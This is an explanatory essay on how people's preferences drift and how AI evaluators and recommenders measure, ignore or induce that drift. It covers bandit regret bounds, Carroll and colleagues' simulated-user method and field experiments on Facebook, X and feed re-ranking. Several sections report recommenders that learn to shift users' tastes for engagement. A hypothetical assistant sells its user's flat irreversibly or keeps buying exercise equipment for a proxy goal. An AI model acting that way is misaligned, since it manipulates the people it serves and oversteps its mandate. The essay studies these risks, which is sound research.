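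The damage can be much worse if the neglected attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, and that at least one neglected attribute can fall a long way. They also show that the problem goes away if the system holds the neglected attributes constant. But the system would then have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things, including delivery times that nobody thought to list at the start.

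Some small errors have large effects even without such a list. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that adds a small reward for reaching a stepping stone toward the real goal. The policy that scores highest on the proxy stays on the stepping stone forever. Ruth's evaluator might similarly have given some credit for buying exercise equipment when she wanted to get fit. If she now owns enough of it, an assistant that optimizes hard could keep buying more.

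*Irreversible actions* cause losses that continue after the evaluator is updated. In month 12, Ruth's assistant sells her large flat and buys a small one near the velodrome. The evaluator is still accurate that month, so the quadratic model puts the loss at zero. Her child is born in month 22. Updating the evaluator then stops further bad purchases, but it doesn't get the large flat back. If living in the small flat causes a loss of 0.2 units a month for ten years, the total is 24. The loss from such a decision depends on how much her preferences change while she lives with the consequences, so even an assistant with a perfectly current evaluator can make this mistake.

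*Sudden changes* cause more loss when they come early. Suppose Ruth's ideal point jumps once, as far as steady drift would move it in 50 months, so that she loses 1 unit in every month afterwards. If it jumps in month 10, she has lost 40 units by month 50, compared with 17 under steady drift. If it jumps in month 45, she has lost only 5. If the jump is equally likely to come in any of the 50 months, the expected loss in month t is t/50, as in the random walk, and the total is again 25. A population average of 25 could therefore include people who lost almost nothing and people who lost nearly 50.

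### Variation budgets and dynamic regret

So far the comparison has been with an ideal assistant that always knows Ruth's current preferences. A real assistant would have to learn of changes from noisy evidence, and would lose something while it caught up. Research on the *multi-armed bandit* problem shows how to calculate the smallest loss that any learner could guarantee. In this problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among K slot machines with unknown average payouts and sees only the payout of the machine he plays.

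Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the average payouts of a gambler's slot machines change over time. They add up the largest change in any machine's average in each round and require the total to be at most a *variation budget* V. The *dynamic regret* is the difference in expected winnings between the gambler and an imaginary player who always picks the machine that is currently best.

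Over T rounds, the best regret that any learner can guarantee is of the order of

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

If V stays fixed and the horizon becomes eight times as long, this grows only fourfold, so the average loss per round shrinks. A frozen evaluator has no such guarantee. Under the same budget, current rewards can differ from the original rewards by up to V, so the reward-gap bound allows a loss of up to 2VT, which grows eightfold. Besbes and colleagues likewise note that even the best single fixed choice can incur a loss proportional to T.

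A learner can't do better because it has to decide how much of the past to keep. Old observations reduce the noise in its estimates but may no longer apply. Besbes and colleagues construct a hard case by dividing the horizon into blocks and making one randomly chosen machine slightly better in each. The advantage is too small for a learner to reliably find the better machine before the block ends. They also simulated a learner that discards what it has learned at regular intervals. With two machines and a fixed budget, its regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67.

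When the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret of even the best learner. This happens when payouts follow Brownian motion, a kind of random walk. If Ruth's preferences move like that, an assistant that keeps learning will always be somewhat behind, but it can avoid the ever-growing gap of the frozen assistant.

The variation budget measures the total distance preferences travel, not how far they end up from where they started, so a large budget doesn't by itself mean that a frozen evaluator will do badly. If Ruth's support for military spending goes from 0.2 to 0.7 and back to 0.2, she has used up 1.0 of the budget, but her day-one evaluator is accurate again. Preferences that keep reverting to a mean keep using up budget, although the loss from freezing the evaluator levels off. In this framework, the gambler's choices also don't affect how the payouts change, so it covers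 exogenous drift but not induced drift.

In reinforcement learning, actions also change the situation, so researchers track both changes in rewards and changes in how the world responds to actions. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each its own budget. Ruth getting tired of cycling counts toward the first budget, while a new baby that keeps her from reading what the assistant sends in the evening counts toward the second, even if her tastes are the same. Mao, Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, find that the best achievable regret again grows roughly as the cube root of the variation budget and as T^(2/3).

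Nobody knows Ruth's variation budget in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes an algorithm that keeps its regret guarantee, of order T^(3/4), without knowing the budgets. But any such learner has to keep exploring. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that this exploration still adds regret even when feedback contains no noise, because an option may improve while nobody is checking it. If the assistant decided in year one that Ruth dislikes opera and never suggested it again, it would have no way to notice that she had come to like it.

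Bui and Huynh analyze the same trade-off between noise and staleness for an agent that infers its user's preferences from its last L steps. The noise shrinks as 1/√L, while the staleness grows in proportion to L and to the rate of drift. If preferences drift eight times as fast, the best history is a quarter as long and the remaining error doubles. In one of their simulated robot tasks, the average reward, measured by current preferences, was 7.3 with no history, 8.6 with four steps and 7.9 with sixteen. Faster drift lowered the score on this task but raised it on another.

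### What happens when training ignores the dates

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies variation budgets to the training of language models. Its method gives older human judgments less weight. For a simple class of policies, the paper's theoretical bound on the loss shrinks with the inverse fourth root of the number of judgments, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many judgments, compared with four times as many for standard methods when preferences don't change.

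The new method was tested on simulated drift. In one experiment, the recorded preferences on survey questions about global issues shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Training that ignored the dates then predicted the latest preferences correctly about 55 per cent of the time, compared with over 60 per cent for the new method. In another experiment, the preferences switched abruptly from one reward model's judgments to another's. When the switch came late and reversed most of the judgments, ignoring the dates lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Adding the date to each prompt made no significant difference in the survey experiment.

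These simulated changes are much larger than most changes in the survey panels. In the abrupt-switch experiments, the two reward models ranked 50 to 100 per cent of the training pairs differently. Son and colleagues report that the methods performed about equally well when no more than 70 per cent of the pairs had changed. Ordinary drift over a year or two might therefore do little damage to a general chatbot, though it could still matter for the people whose preferences changed.

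### How long evaluators really last

Fifty months is a long time for a language model to stay in service. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Anthropic's *Release Notes* set October 22, 2025 as the retirement date for two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, about 16 and 12 months after the June and October 2024 dates in their names. The automation company Make told its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that Claude Sonnet 4 would become unavailable on Anthropic's own service that day, 13 months after the date in the model's name.

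Some models may stay in use longer. Anthropic lists active models that it will retire no sooner than September 1, 2027. It says that it retires old models to free up capacity for new ones, so the schedule doesn't reflect any estimate of how long people's preferences last. Other companies' schedules may differ, and a model that people can download and run themselves may have no retirement date.

With the illustrative numbers from earlier, an evaluator in service for its first 16 months loses 2.6 of 16 units under the random walk and 0.5 under steady drift. On those assumptions, designers could reasonably freeze it and accept the loss. But an evaluator starts to go stale when someone measures the preferences, which may be long before the company releases the model. If the judgments were already a year old at release, the evaluator would lose 6.4 units over the same 16 months of service under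 the random walk and 2.7 under steady drift.

Parts of the evaluator can also outlast the model. If Ruth's assistant stores a profile of her, the company can connect a new language model to the old profile. At 12 to 16 months per model, she would go through four or five models in her five years. Each new model might be better at acting on a profile in which she is childless and loves cycling. As with the early-morning deliveries, this could make the outdated parts more harmful.

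Preference data can last even longer, since developers can reuse it whenever they train a new model. A company could replace its chatbot every year and still train each new one on the same people's preferences from years ago. The 2025 version of Son and colleagues' paper uses prompts and replies from datasets published in 2022 and 2023, though with new labels from reward models. These labels may not bring the preferences up to date, because the reward models may be outdated too.

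Written principles probably go out of date more slowly if they are general enough. Like the food rule that took Ruth's income as an input, "stay within her budget" still works after a pay cut, while "prefer quality over price" doesn't. But general principles leave more to interpretation, and each new model may interpret them differently. Ruth could then get different treatment even though neither the principles nor her preferences had changed.

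## Estimating natural drift with simulated recommender users

If Ruth's designers want to update her evaluator for exogenous drift only, they need to know how her preferences would have changed without the assistant, which nobody can observe. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating this drift from the logs recommenders already keep of what each user saw and picked. They tested the method only on simulated users.

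### From clicks to preferences

At each step, the recommender shows the user a *slate*, a list of items, and the user picks one. The vector uₜ represents the user's preferences at step t, and xₜ represents the item picked. The user's engagement is the inner product xₜ·uₜ. In the experiments, all these vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between the item and the preferences. Engagement is 1 when the two vectors match exactly, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

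The log contains slates and picks but no preferences. To infer the preferences, designers have to assume a *choice model*, a rule for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item. Carroll and colleagues use

probability of picking x ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β x·u)

where β sets how consistently people pick what they like. If β is 0, they pick from the slate at random.

The next step is to train a neural network on the log. From a user's history so far, the network produces a probability distribution over her next preferences. The choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to predict her next pick, and training adjusts the network to make the picks in the log as probable as possible. Training uses no record of users' actual preferences, so the network learns preferences that would explain the picks if the choice model were right.

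Sometimes several sets of preferences explain the same picks equally well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this but report that it caused no trouble in their experiments, where they limited the network to a mixture of a few bell-shaped curves around the circle.

### Rolling the user forward

Designers can use the trained network to simulate a user of a recommender before deploying it. The recommender produces a slate, and the designers sample the user's choice from the predicted probabilities. They add the slate and the choice to the user's history, get the network's next estimate of the user's preferences, and repeat. They then average many runs to forecast those preferences.

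This forecast starts from Ruth as she is today, so it includes any influence her assistant has already had on her. To estimate her natural drift, designers need to start from her preferences before that influence. Carroll and colleagues train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from her later picks, and a third to predict how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender. Logs don't show what users would have picked under that recommender, so the third network is trained to reconstruct their actual picks from their estimated initial preferences. It was somewhat less accurate than the other two. One likely reason is that it starts from an estimate of the user's preferences alone, without the beliefs and moods that also affect how she changes.

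The comparator is a recommender that shows everyone items at random, in proportion to their availability. Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to compare against a user who could see all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed. Because no such user exists, they use random recommendations, which at least stop the recommender from deciding what each user sees. They call the resulting changes in preferences *natural preference shifts*.

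### The distance formula and the penalized objective

Let vₜ be the preferences the user would have had at step t on some course that the designers trust. The distance between her actual course and the trusted one is

D(u, v) = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

Each term is how much more Ruth likes her pick than she would have liked it on the trusted course. Suppose natural drift would have put her tastes at 30°, but the recommender has moved them to 90°. If she picks an item at 90°, that step adds 1 − cos 60° = 0.5. If she picks an item at 60°, the step adds nothing because the item is 30° from both sets of tastes, even though her tastes are 60° from where natural drift would have put them.

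So D measures whether people would have liked what they got if they had changed naturally, not how far they have changed. That suits an evaluator, whose job is to score what the system delivers. But D would be poor at detecting political manipulation, because a recommender could change Ruth's politics a lot while showing her only moderate articles.

The paper uses two trusted courses. One keeps the user's initial preferences u₀ throughout, and the other is her natural course nₜ. The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement:

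Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ] − ν₁D(u, u₀) − ν₂D(u, n)

If we collect the terms, current preferences have weight 1 − ν₁ − ν₂, initial preferences ν₁ and natural preferences ν₂. Setting both penalties to one third gives all three the same weight, as in the experiments, and the recommender in effect maximizes

Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ + xₜ·u₀ + xₜ·nₜ]

The first term is the person's moment-to-moment approval, the second a frozen evaluator, and the third a counterfactual evaluator. Carroll and colleagues describe the mixture as a hedge, since they don't fully trust any of the three.

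### The test on simulated users

The test needed simulated users because no one can look up a real person's true preferences to check an estimate. These users adapt their tastes to what they expect to be offered, following a model adapted from work by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. They expect future slates to contain even more of whatever was common in the last one, because the model cubes each item's share. If there were only two kinds of item, a slate that was 60 per cent defence articles would lead a user to expect 77 per cent in future. She then tends to move towards preferences that such slates would satisfy, though her present preferences still count for a lot.

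The simulated users start out around 130° on the circle. Carroll and colleagues built in two regions, around 80° and 270°, where users choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement there. The effect is stronger at 270°. Under random recommendations, most users drift towards 80°. A recommender that plans ahead can get more engagement by moving them to 270°.

The simulated log contained 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 used to train the networks and 2,500 to check them. The table gives each recommender's total engagement, averaged over 1,000 trajectories, with the same picks scored under each of three sets of preferences. A *myopic* recommender maximizes only the current step's score, while the others use reinforcement learning to plan further ahead.

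| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty got the most engagement by moving users to tastes they would not otherwise have had. With their initial tastes, users would have been indifferent to what they ended up picking, and with the tastes they would have developed naturally, they would have disliked it. The score under natural tastes is lower because 80° is almost opposite 270° on the circle.

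With the penalty, the recommender stayed much closer to both trusted courses. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but a company that depends on engagement might not. It was also lower than the engagement of the myopic recommender, which had no penalty. The penalized recommender's three scores add up to 16.05, against 6.33 without the penalty, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the recommender was trained on that sum.

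More surprisingly, the myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the recommender that planned ahead, only less strongly, even though it had no incentive to influence their future preferences. Shortening the planning horizon therefore reduced induced drift in this simulation but did not prevent it.

### When designers have to learn how users change

In that test, the recommenders trained on the simulated users, and the researchers computed the scores from the users' known dynamics. A real company doesn't know its users' dynamics and might not want to train an untested recommender on them. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the learned user model in place of the users. The penalized recommender then scored 5.48 by current, 5.61 by initial and 4.43 by natural preferences, close to its earlier results. Without the penalty, the scores were 6.40, −1.24 and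 −1.83.

The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders than for training them. The next table compares the model's estimates of the reinforcement-learning recommenders' natural-preference scores with the true values in the simulation.

| Recommender | True natural-preference score | Learned model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the simulated users | −1.09 | 2.05 |
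| No penalty, trained on the learned model | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Penalized, trained on the simulated users | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Penalized, trained on the learned model | 4.43 | 4.41 |

For the penalized recommenders, the estimates are off by 0.7 at most. For the other two, they are more than 3 points too high, and positive when the true values are negative. The model was least accurate for the recommenders that were most important to catch, perhaps because they took users to places that were rare in the log. Carroll and colleagues correctly stress that the total scores still rank the penalized recommenders above the others, which is useful. But a company that approved any recommender with a positive estimated natural-preference score would have approved all four.

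The log also helped, because in half of its trajectories the recommender had shown the same slate as the random comparator 80 per cent of the time. The network was therefore trained on many users in nearly natural conditions. The researchers designed the log this way to represent a platform whose earlier systems resembled the safe recommender. A log from a recommender tuned for clicks would contain far fewer such examples.

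### Removing the incentive doesn't stop the drift

Farquhar and colleagues used another simulation to test path-specific objectives, which score a recommender as if it had left people's preferences alone. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built that simulation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* to study recommenders that gain by changing their users.

In the simulation, users who like what they see visit more often, and users always become more interested in the topics they are shown. The recommender is a small neural network trained only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which 20 recommenders run side by side and, every ten steps, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. Over 20 trials, this made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The selection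 favored recommenders whose users had become easier to predict, even though no individual recommender was planning ahead. A company could accidentally do the same by keeping whichever version of its recommender had the best figures last quarter.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it wouldn't benefit from the changes it had caused. This *context swapping* worked in two very simple test problems but not in the news simulation. Farquhar and colleagues later found that it reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but led to more drift in the end because the recommenders became more accurate.

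Their own version simulated 10 types of user and 10 types of article for 2,000 steps, with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since a recommender may reasonably earn loyalty by giving good service. At each round of selection, they scored each recommender by the clicks it would have received from users with substitute interests. They tried three substitutes: the users' initial interests, their interests after random recommendations, and a forecast in which each user's preference for their favorite topic grew slightly at every step.

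All three slowed the drift by similar amounts with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like, and in this simulation that makes them like those topics more, whether or not the recommender benefits. Even a completely random recommender caused some drift.

That last result complicates the use of random recommendations to estimate natural drift. In the simulation, only recommendations change users' interests, so there would be no drift without a recommender. Designers who used random recommendations as the baseline would still measure some "natural" drift, all of it caused by those recommendations.

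### Where random recommendations lead

A mathematical model suggests where that drift might go. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If p is the user's preference vector and q is the item she has just seen, her new preferences point in the direction of

p + η(p·q)q

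where η sets how strongly each item affects her.

Suppose a recommender draws items at random from a fixed mix. Dean and Morgenstern show that a user's preferences will very probably converge on a single direction determined by the mix. The result needs some conditions, including that each new item affects her less than the last and that she starts within 45° of that direction. For example, if three quarters of the items lie at 0° and a quarter at 60°, the direction is about 10°. A user who started at 50° would end up there, even though the recommender did not tailor its choices to her.

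So if three quarters of a platform's articles are celebrity gossip, this model's "natural" Ruth has come to like celebrity gossip. The mix of articles isn't natural either, because publishers write more of what earlier recommenders promoted. Spreading the items evenly in all directions doesn't solve the problem. Dean and Morgenstern cite a 2019 result by Hązła and colleagues that when people all see the same items, chosen uniformly at random, the population almost surely splits into two opposite camps in the long run.

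Unlike the simulated users, real users can also leave. Carroll and colleagues make every user pick something from every slate, though they note that adding a "none of these" option would fix this. Ruth would probably not read random articles for five years, so this baseline may describe preference changes she would never have gone through.

Carroll and colleagues call their baseline of random recommendations an approximation. They say that a policy that strays far from the trusted courses needs investigating, which leaves open that it is harmless. This is a good answer if the baseline serves as an alarm, because a person can look into each case and dismiss it. It is less convincing if the baseline becomes part of the objective, because the system will then use it to steer people's feeds for years without anyone reviewing the individual cases.

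### Errors in the choice model, and events outside the log

A wrong choice model can make a steady preference look like a changing one. Suppose Ruth prefers a defence column to a race report by 1 unit and β is 1. Given equal numbers of both, she picks the column 73 per cent of the time. Later she has more time to choose carefully, and β rises to 2. She now picks the column 88 per cent of the time, and designers who assume that β is still 1 will conclude that her preference has doubled.

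Carroll and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving their network a choice model with the wrong values of β. Its estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, though larger errors in β made them worse. Wrong choice models also tended to predict users' picks less well, which a company can observe without knowing anyone's true preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming some choice model is nearly unavoidable, and that earlier work assumed much more by writing out the whole process of preference change by hand.

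Checking predictions won't catch every error. Ruth's log doesn't record the war. In her third year, the assistant shows her more defence articles because journalists are writing more of them, and she likes them more because of the war. In the log, defence slates come first and an interest in defence follows, so the network may learn that the slates cause the interest. It would still predict her wartime picks well. But if the designers then simulated her under random slates with fewer defence articles, the simulated Ruth would barely change her mind, and they would count the war's effect as induced drift. Neither simulation could reveal this problem, because nothing happens to their users except recommendations.

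### The pull of the initial preferences

Penalizing distance from a person's initial preferences also penalizes exogenous drift. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the initial-preference measure "very crude". They say they don't want a system that actively keeps people's preferences static, which is partly why they combine the measure with natural shifts.

The combination helps less than one might hope. Suppose the war moves Ruth's tastes from 0° to 60° and the recommender has no effect on her. If the natural baseline includes the war, two of the three terms in the penalized objective favor items at 60° and one favors items at 0°, so the best compromise is at 41°. If the designers' model omits the war, only her current preferences favor 60°, and the best item is at 19°. The penalty then moves the recommendation more than two thirds of the way back to her tastes before the war,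 even though the recommender never influenced her.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often better, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. The initial-preference penalty gives the system an incentive to preserve preferences.

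The second design that Dean and Morgenstern study rewards the recommender only for keeping the user's preferences close to their starting point. In their model, even repeatedly showing her the closest available item fails, because she gradually moves towards it. The recommender has to keep her in place by constantly steering her with a mix of items whose pulls cancel out. Their model contains no exogenous drift, and they leave preferences that evolve without recommendations to future work. A long-running evaluator would need to follow those preferences.

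### Ten steps and five years

A ten-step test can miss slow influence almost entirely. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, if η stays constant and the user sees the same item every time, the tangent of the angle between her preferences and the item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η at each step. For example, if η is 0.005 and her preferences start 60° from the item, they are still 58.7° away after ten steps, a change that would be hard to detect in noisy clicks. After five years of daily recommendations, they are less than a tenth of a degree away.

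The steps in the simulated log don't stand for any particular length of time. If each step lasted six months, ten would cover Ruth's five years, but a real log of those years would hold thousands of picks. Simulating a user for thousands of steps is also harder than for ten, because the network uses its own simulated picks as history. If it slightly overestimates Ruth's interest in defence in the first month, it will simulate too many defence picks and start the second month from those.

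### Work on real logs

Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their results would carry over to real people. They expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for instance through beliefs about the world, in which case the method might need much more data and more varied data. They also chose a setting where a recommender that plans ahead could gain from manipulating users, which may not be true in other settings.

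The theoretical work that followed doesn't fill this gap. Dean and Morgenstern fit their model to no data and leave open how to estimate such dynamics. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) derives equations for how preferences change from three effects that psychologists have documented. These equations are better grounded than a convenient guess, but the paper's experiments are again simulations.

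Some newer papers do use real logs, but for a different purpose. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures drift in Amazon reviews by how much the categories of a user's items change from one period to the next, how much the user's average rating varies, and what share of the items are new to the user. If someone reviewed only bicycle parts one year and only baby equipment the next, the first measure would reach its maximum, although perhaps only their circumstances had changed. The measures also don't separate what users sought out from what a recommender showed them.

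*Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) looks for signs of drift to divide long user histories into periods of consistent taste. On one public dataset, this raised the share of relevant items that reached the top 20 recommendations by 21.6 per cent over an existing system. The result is evidence that accounting for drift improves predictions, but it does not show what caused the drift. In *PEARL* (2026), the researchers create the drift themselves by reversing users' rewards, so that the best item becomes the worst. They note that real drift is typically gradual, and in one experiment they spread the reversal over three rounds of training for three quarters of the users.

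None of these papers checks an estimate of natural drift against real users, so they give no evidence that the method works outside a simulation. Better prediction alone wouldn't show that it does. Suppose Ruth's interest in cycling fell during a year in which the recommender showed her fewer race reports. She may have got bored, and the recommender adjusted, or it may have stopped showing her the races, and she forgot about them. Both explanations fit the log and predict the same next click, but they imply different preferences after a year of random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model that anticipates people's behavior well would deserve some confidence. A company could test this properly by giving some users recommendations that didn't depend on their tastes, then comparing what they picked with what the model had predicted.

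## Measuring induced drift in experiments with real users

Carroll and colleagues wrote, when they proposed estimating natural drift from logs, that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence recommenders have on people's preferences in practice. An experiment can measure influence without a model of how people change, because researchers can withhold the system from some users and see how they change without it.

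Suppose a company has 4,000 customers like Ruth. It randomly gives half of them an assistant that chooses their news and the other half the same assistant with a fixed newspaper in place of its choices. A war breaks out that year. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for military spending rises by 0.30 in the assistant group and by 0.20 in the newspaper group. Both groups lived through the same war, so the newspaper group's 0.20 estimates the exogenous drift, and the difference of 0.10 between the groups estimates the induced drift. The company can make this estimate without knowing that the war affected anyone's views, whereas a simulation from logs can wrongly attribute the effect of an unrecorded event to the recommender.

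The coin toss is essential because, if customers chose for themselves, those who wanted an assistant might also follow the news most closely. They might have shifted by 0.27 even without it. In that case, the company would still see a difference of 0.10, although the assistant had added only 0.03.

Noise in people's answers makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the noise affects both groups alike. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference is about 0.01 with 2,000 people in each group and about 0.04 with 100.

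The result is an average, so the company can't use it to work out how much of Ruth's own change the assistant caused. A difference of 0.10 could mean that everyone moved a little or that a fifth of the customers moved by 0.50. A difference of zero could mean that shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing how spread out the two groups' answers are, or by looking at subgroups they chose in advance.

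### Same ads, different histories

If Ruth's assistant starts sending her dull articles, she will immediately open fewer, even if her tastes haven't changed. To find out whether her tastes have changed, researchers have to compare people who see the same things now but saw different things in the past.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether people learn to ignore search ads or to pay more attention to them. Google identified browsers by their cookies and showed one group an altered selection of ads, usually for about three months, while another group got the normal selection. Both groups then got identical ads. Any difference in how often users in the two groups clicked during this *post-period* had to come from what they had seen in the preceding months.

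A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers also drew a new comparison group each day from a large pool of browsers that nearly always saw the normal ads. On any given day, the newly exposed and long-exposed browsers saw the same altered ads and differed only in their past exposure to them.

Suppose people used to the normal ads click on 10 per cent of them. Newly exposed people click on 8 per cent of the altered ads, and people who have seen the altered ads for three months click on 7 per cent. The 2-point drop comes from the ads themselves, and the further 1-point drop comes from a change in the people. Hohnhold and colleagues had found it practically impossible to isolate the change in the people with a statistical model, because seasons and other updates to the system could alter the effect of the ads themselves by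 more than the entire change in the people.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports results for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's tendency to click moved towards a new level and flattened out, roughly along an exponential curve. The change depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. The effects on phones were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

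People whose browsers keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, and this could be producing the results. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that if it were, ad quality wouldn't predict the results so reliably. They also report that larger doses of a treatment had correspondingly larger effects.

The experiments therefore give good evidence that a system can change people's later behavior within months, but weaker evidence that it changes their preferences. Someone who stops clicking after a run of poor ads may still want the same products but have learned that the ads rarely lead to them, which is a change in factual belief.

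### Switching a feed algorithm off

Political attitudes are closer to what worried the designers of frozen evaluators. The largest tests on this subject come from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one.

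Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But after three months, the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

This is a *null result*, meaning that any effect was too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. Switching off Facebook's algorithm probably did not remove the influence it had already had on people's politics, so the result doesn't show that this influence was small.

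### Switching one on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, 76 per cent of the participants were already using X's algorithmic feed and 24 per cent its chronological feed. Without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

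Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off made no detectable difference (an estimated 0.02 standard deviations). Neither switch detectably affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party.

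Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arises partly from whom people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. Those people would keep seeing the posts after returning to a chronological feed. If the researchers had given everyone a chronological feed at the end, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had not.

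This would also explain the null result at Meta, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured people's views while they were still using the algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show that the shift of 0.12 would have lasted once people switched back. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could account for some of it. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

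### Replacing one algorithm with another

A third kind of trial still ranks posts by algorithm but changes which ones are promoted. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, beginning shortly before the 2024 US election. The control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The others got one of five alternatives, such as a ranking that promoted compassionate and reasoned posts, or one that added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

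After up to six months, the alternatives together lowered *affective polarization*, people's preference for their own party's supporters over the other's, by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

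The result is small, but it suggests that how a feed ranks posts can affect political feelings over several months. It can't show how much the platforms' own rankings had contributed to polarization. The gap would narrow by the same amount if the usual algorithms had been widening it, or if they had no effect and the new ones were reducing it. The induced drift would have come from the usual algorithms in the first case and from the new ones in the second.

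### Disputes over the null results

A more specific problem with the Meta experiment is that many of the control group's feeds changed partway through. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the time of the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Using a separate dataset, the paper estimates that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

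Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. We can roughly estimate how much of this gap the emergency changes might explain by setting the chronological share to 100, which makes the algorithmic share 59.1. Undoing a fall of 24 per cent raises the algorithmic share to 59.1 ÷ 0.76 = 77.8, only 22 per cent below the chronological share. This probably overcorrects, since the fall began on 3 November, well into the trial, and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

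Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This addresses the criticism that the findings may not apply to other algorithms, but it doesn't fully address Bagchi and colleagues' complaint that the control group's algorithm was itself changing and that readers were not told.

A later study from the same collaboration offers some indirect support for the original finding on attitudes. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a UTS commentary by a misinformation researcher, reports that the researchers removed untrustworthy content from people's feeds during the same election and found no measurable change in their beliefs. If removing this content had no detectable effect, a 24 per cent reduction in the control group is unlikely to have hidden a large one. The commentary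 also warns that platforms may use the study to clear themselves of blame.

Working with a platform gives researchers more access but less independence. A platform that knows about an experiment could change its algorithm to look better, and Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. Gauthier and colleagues avoided some of these problems by working without X, but they had a smaller sample and relied mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they had used. X could also have changed its algorithm during the trial without their knowledge.

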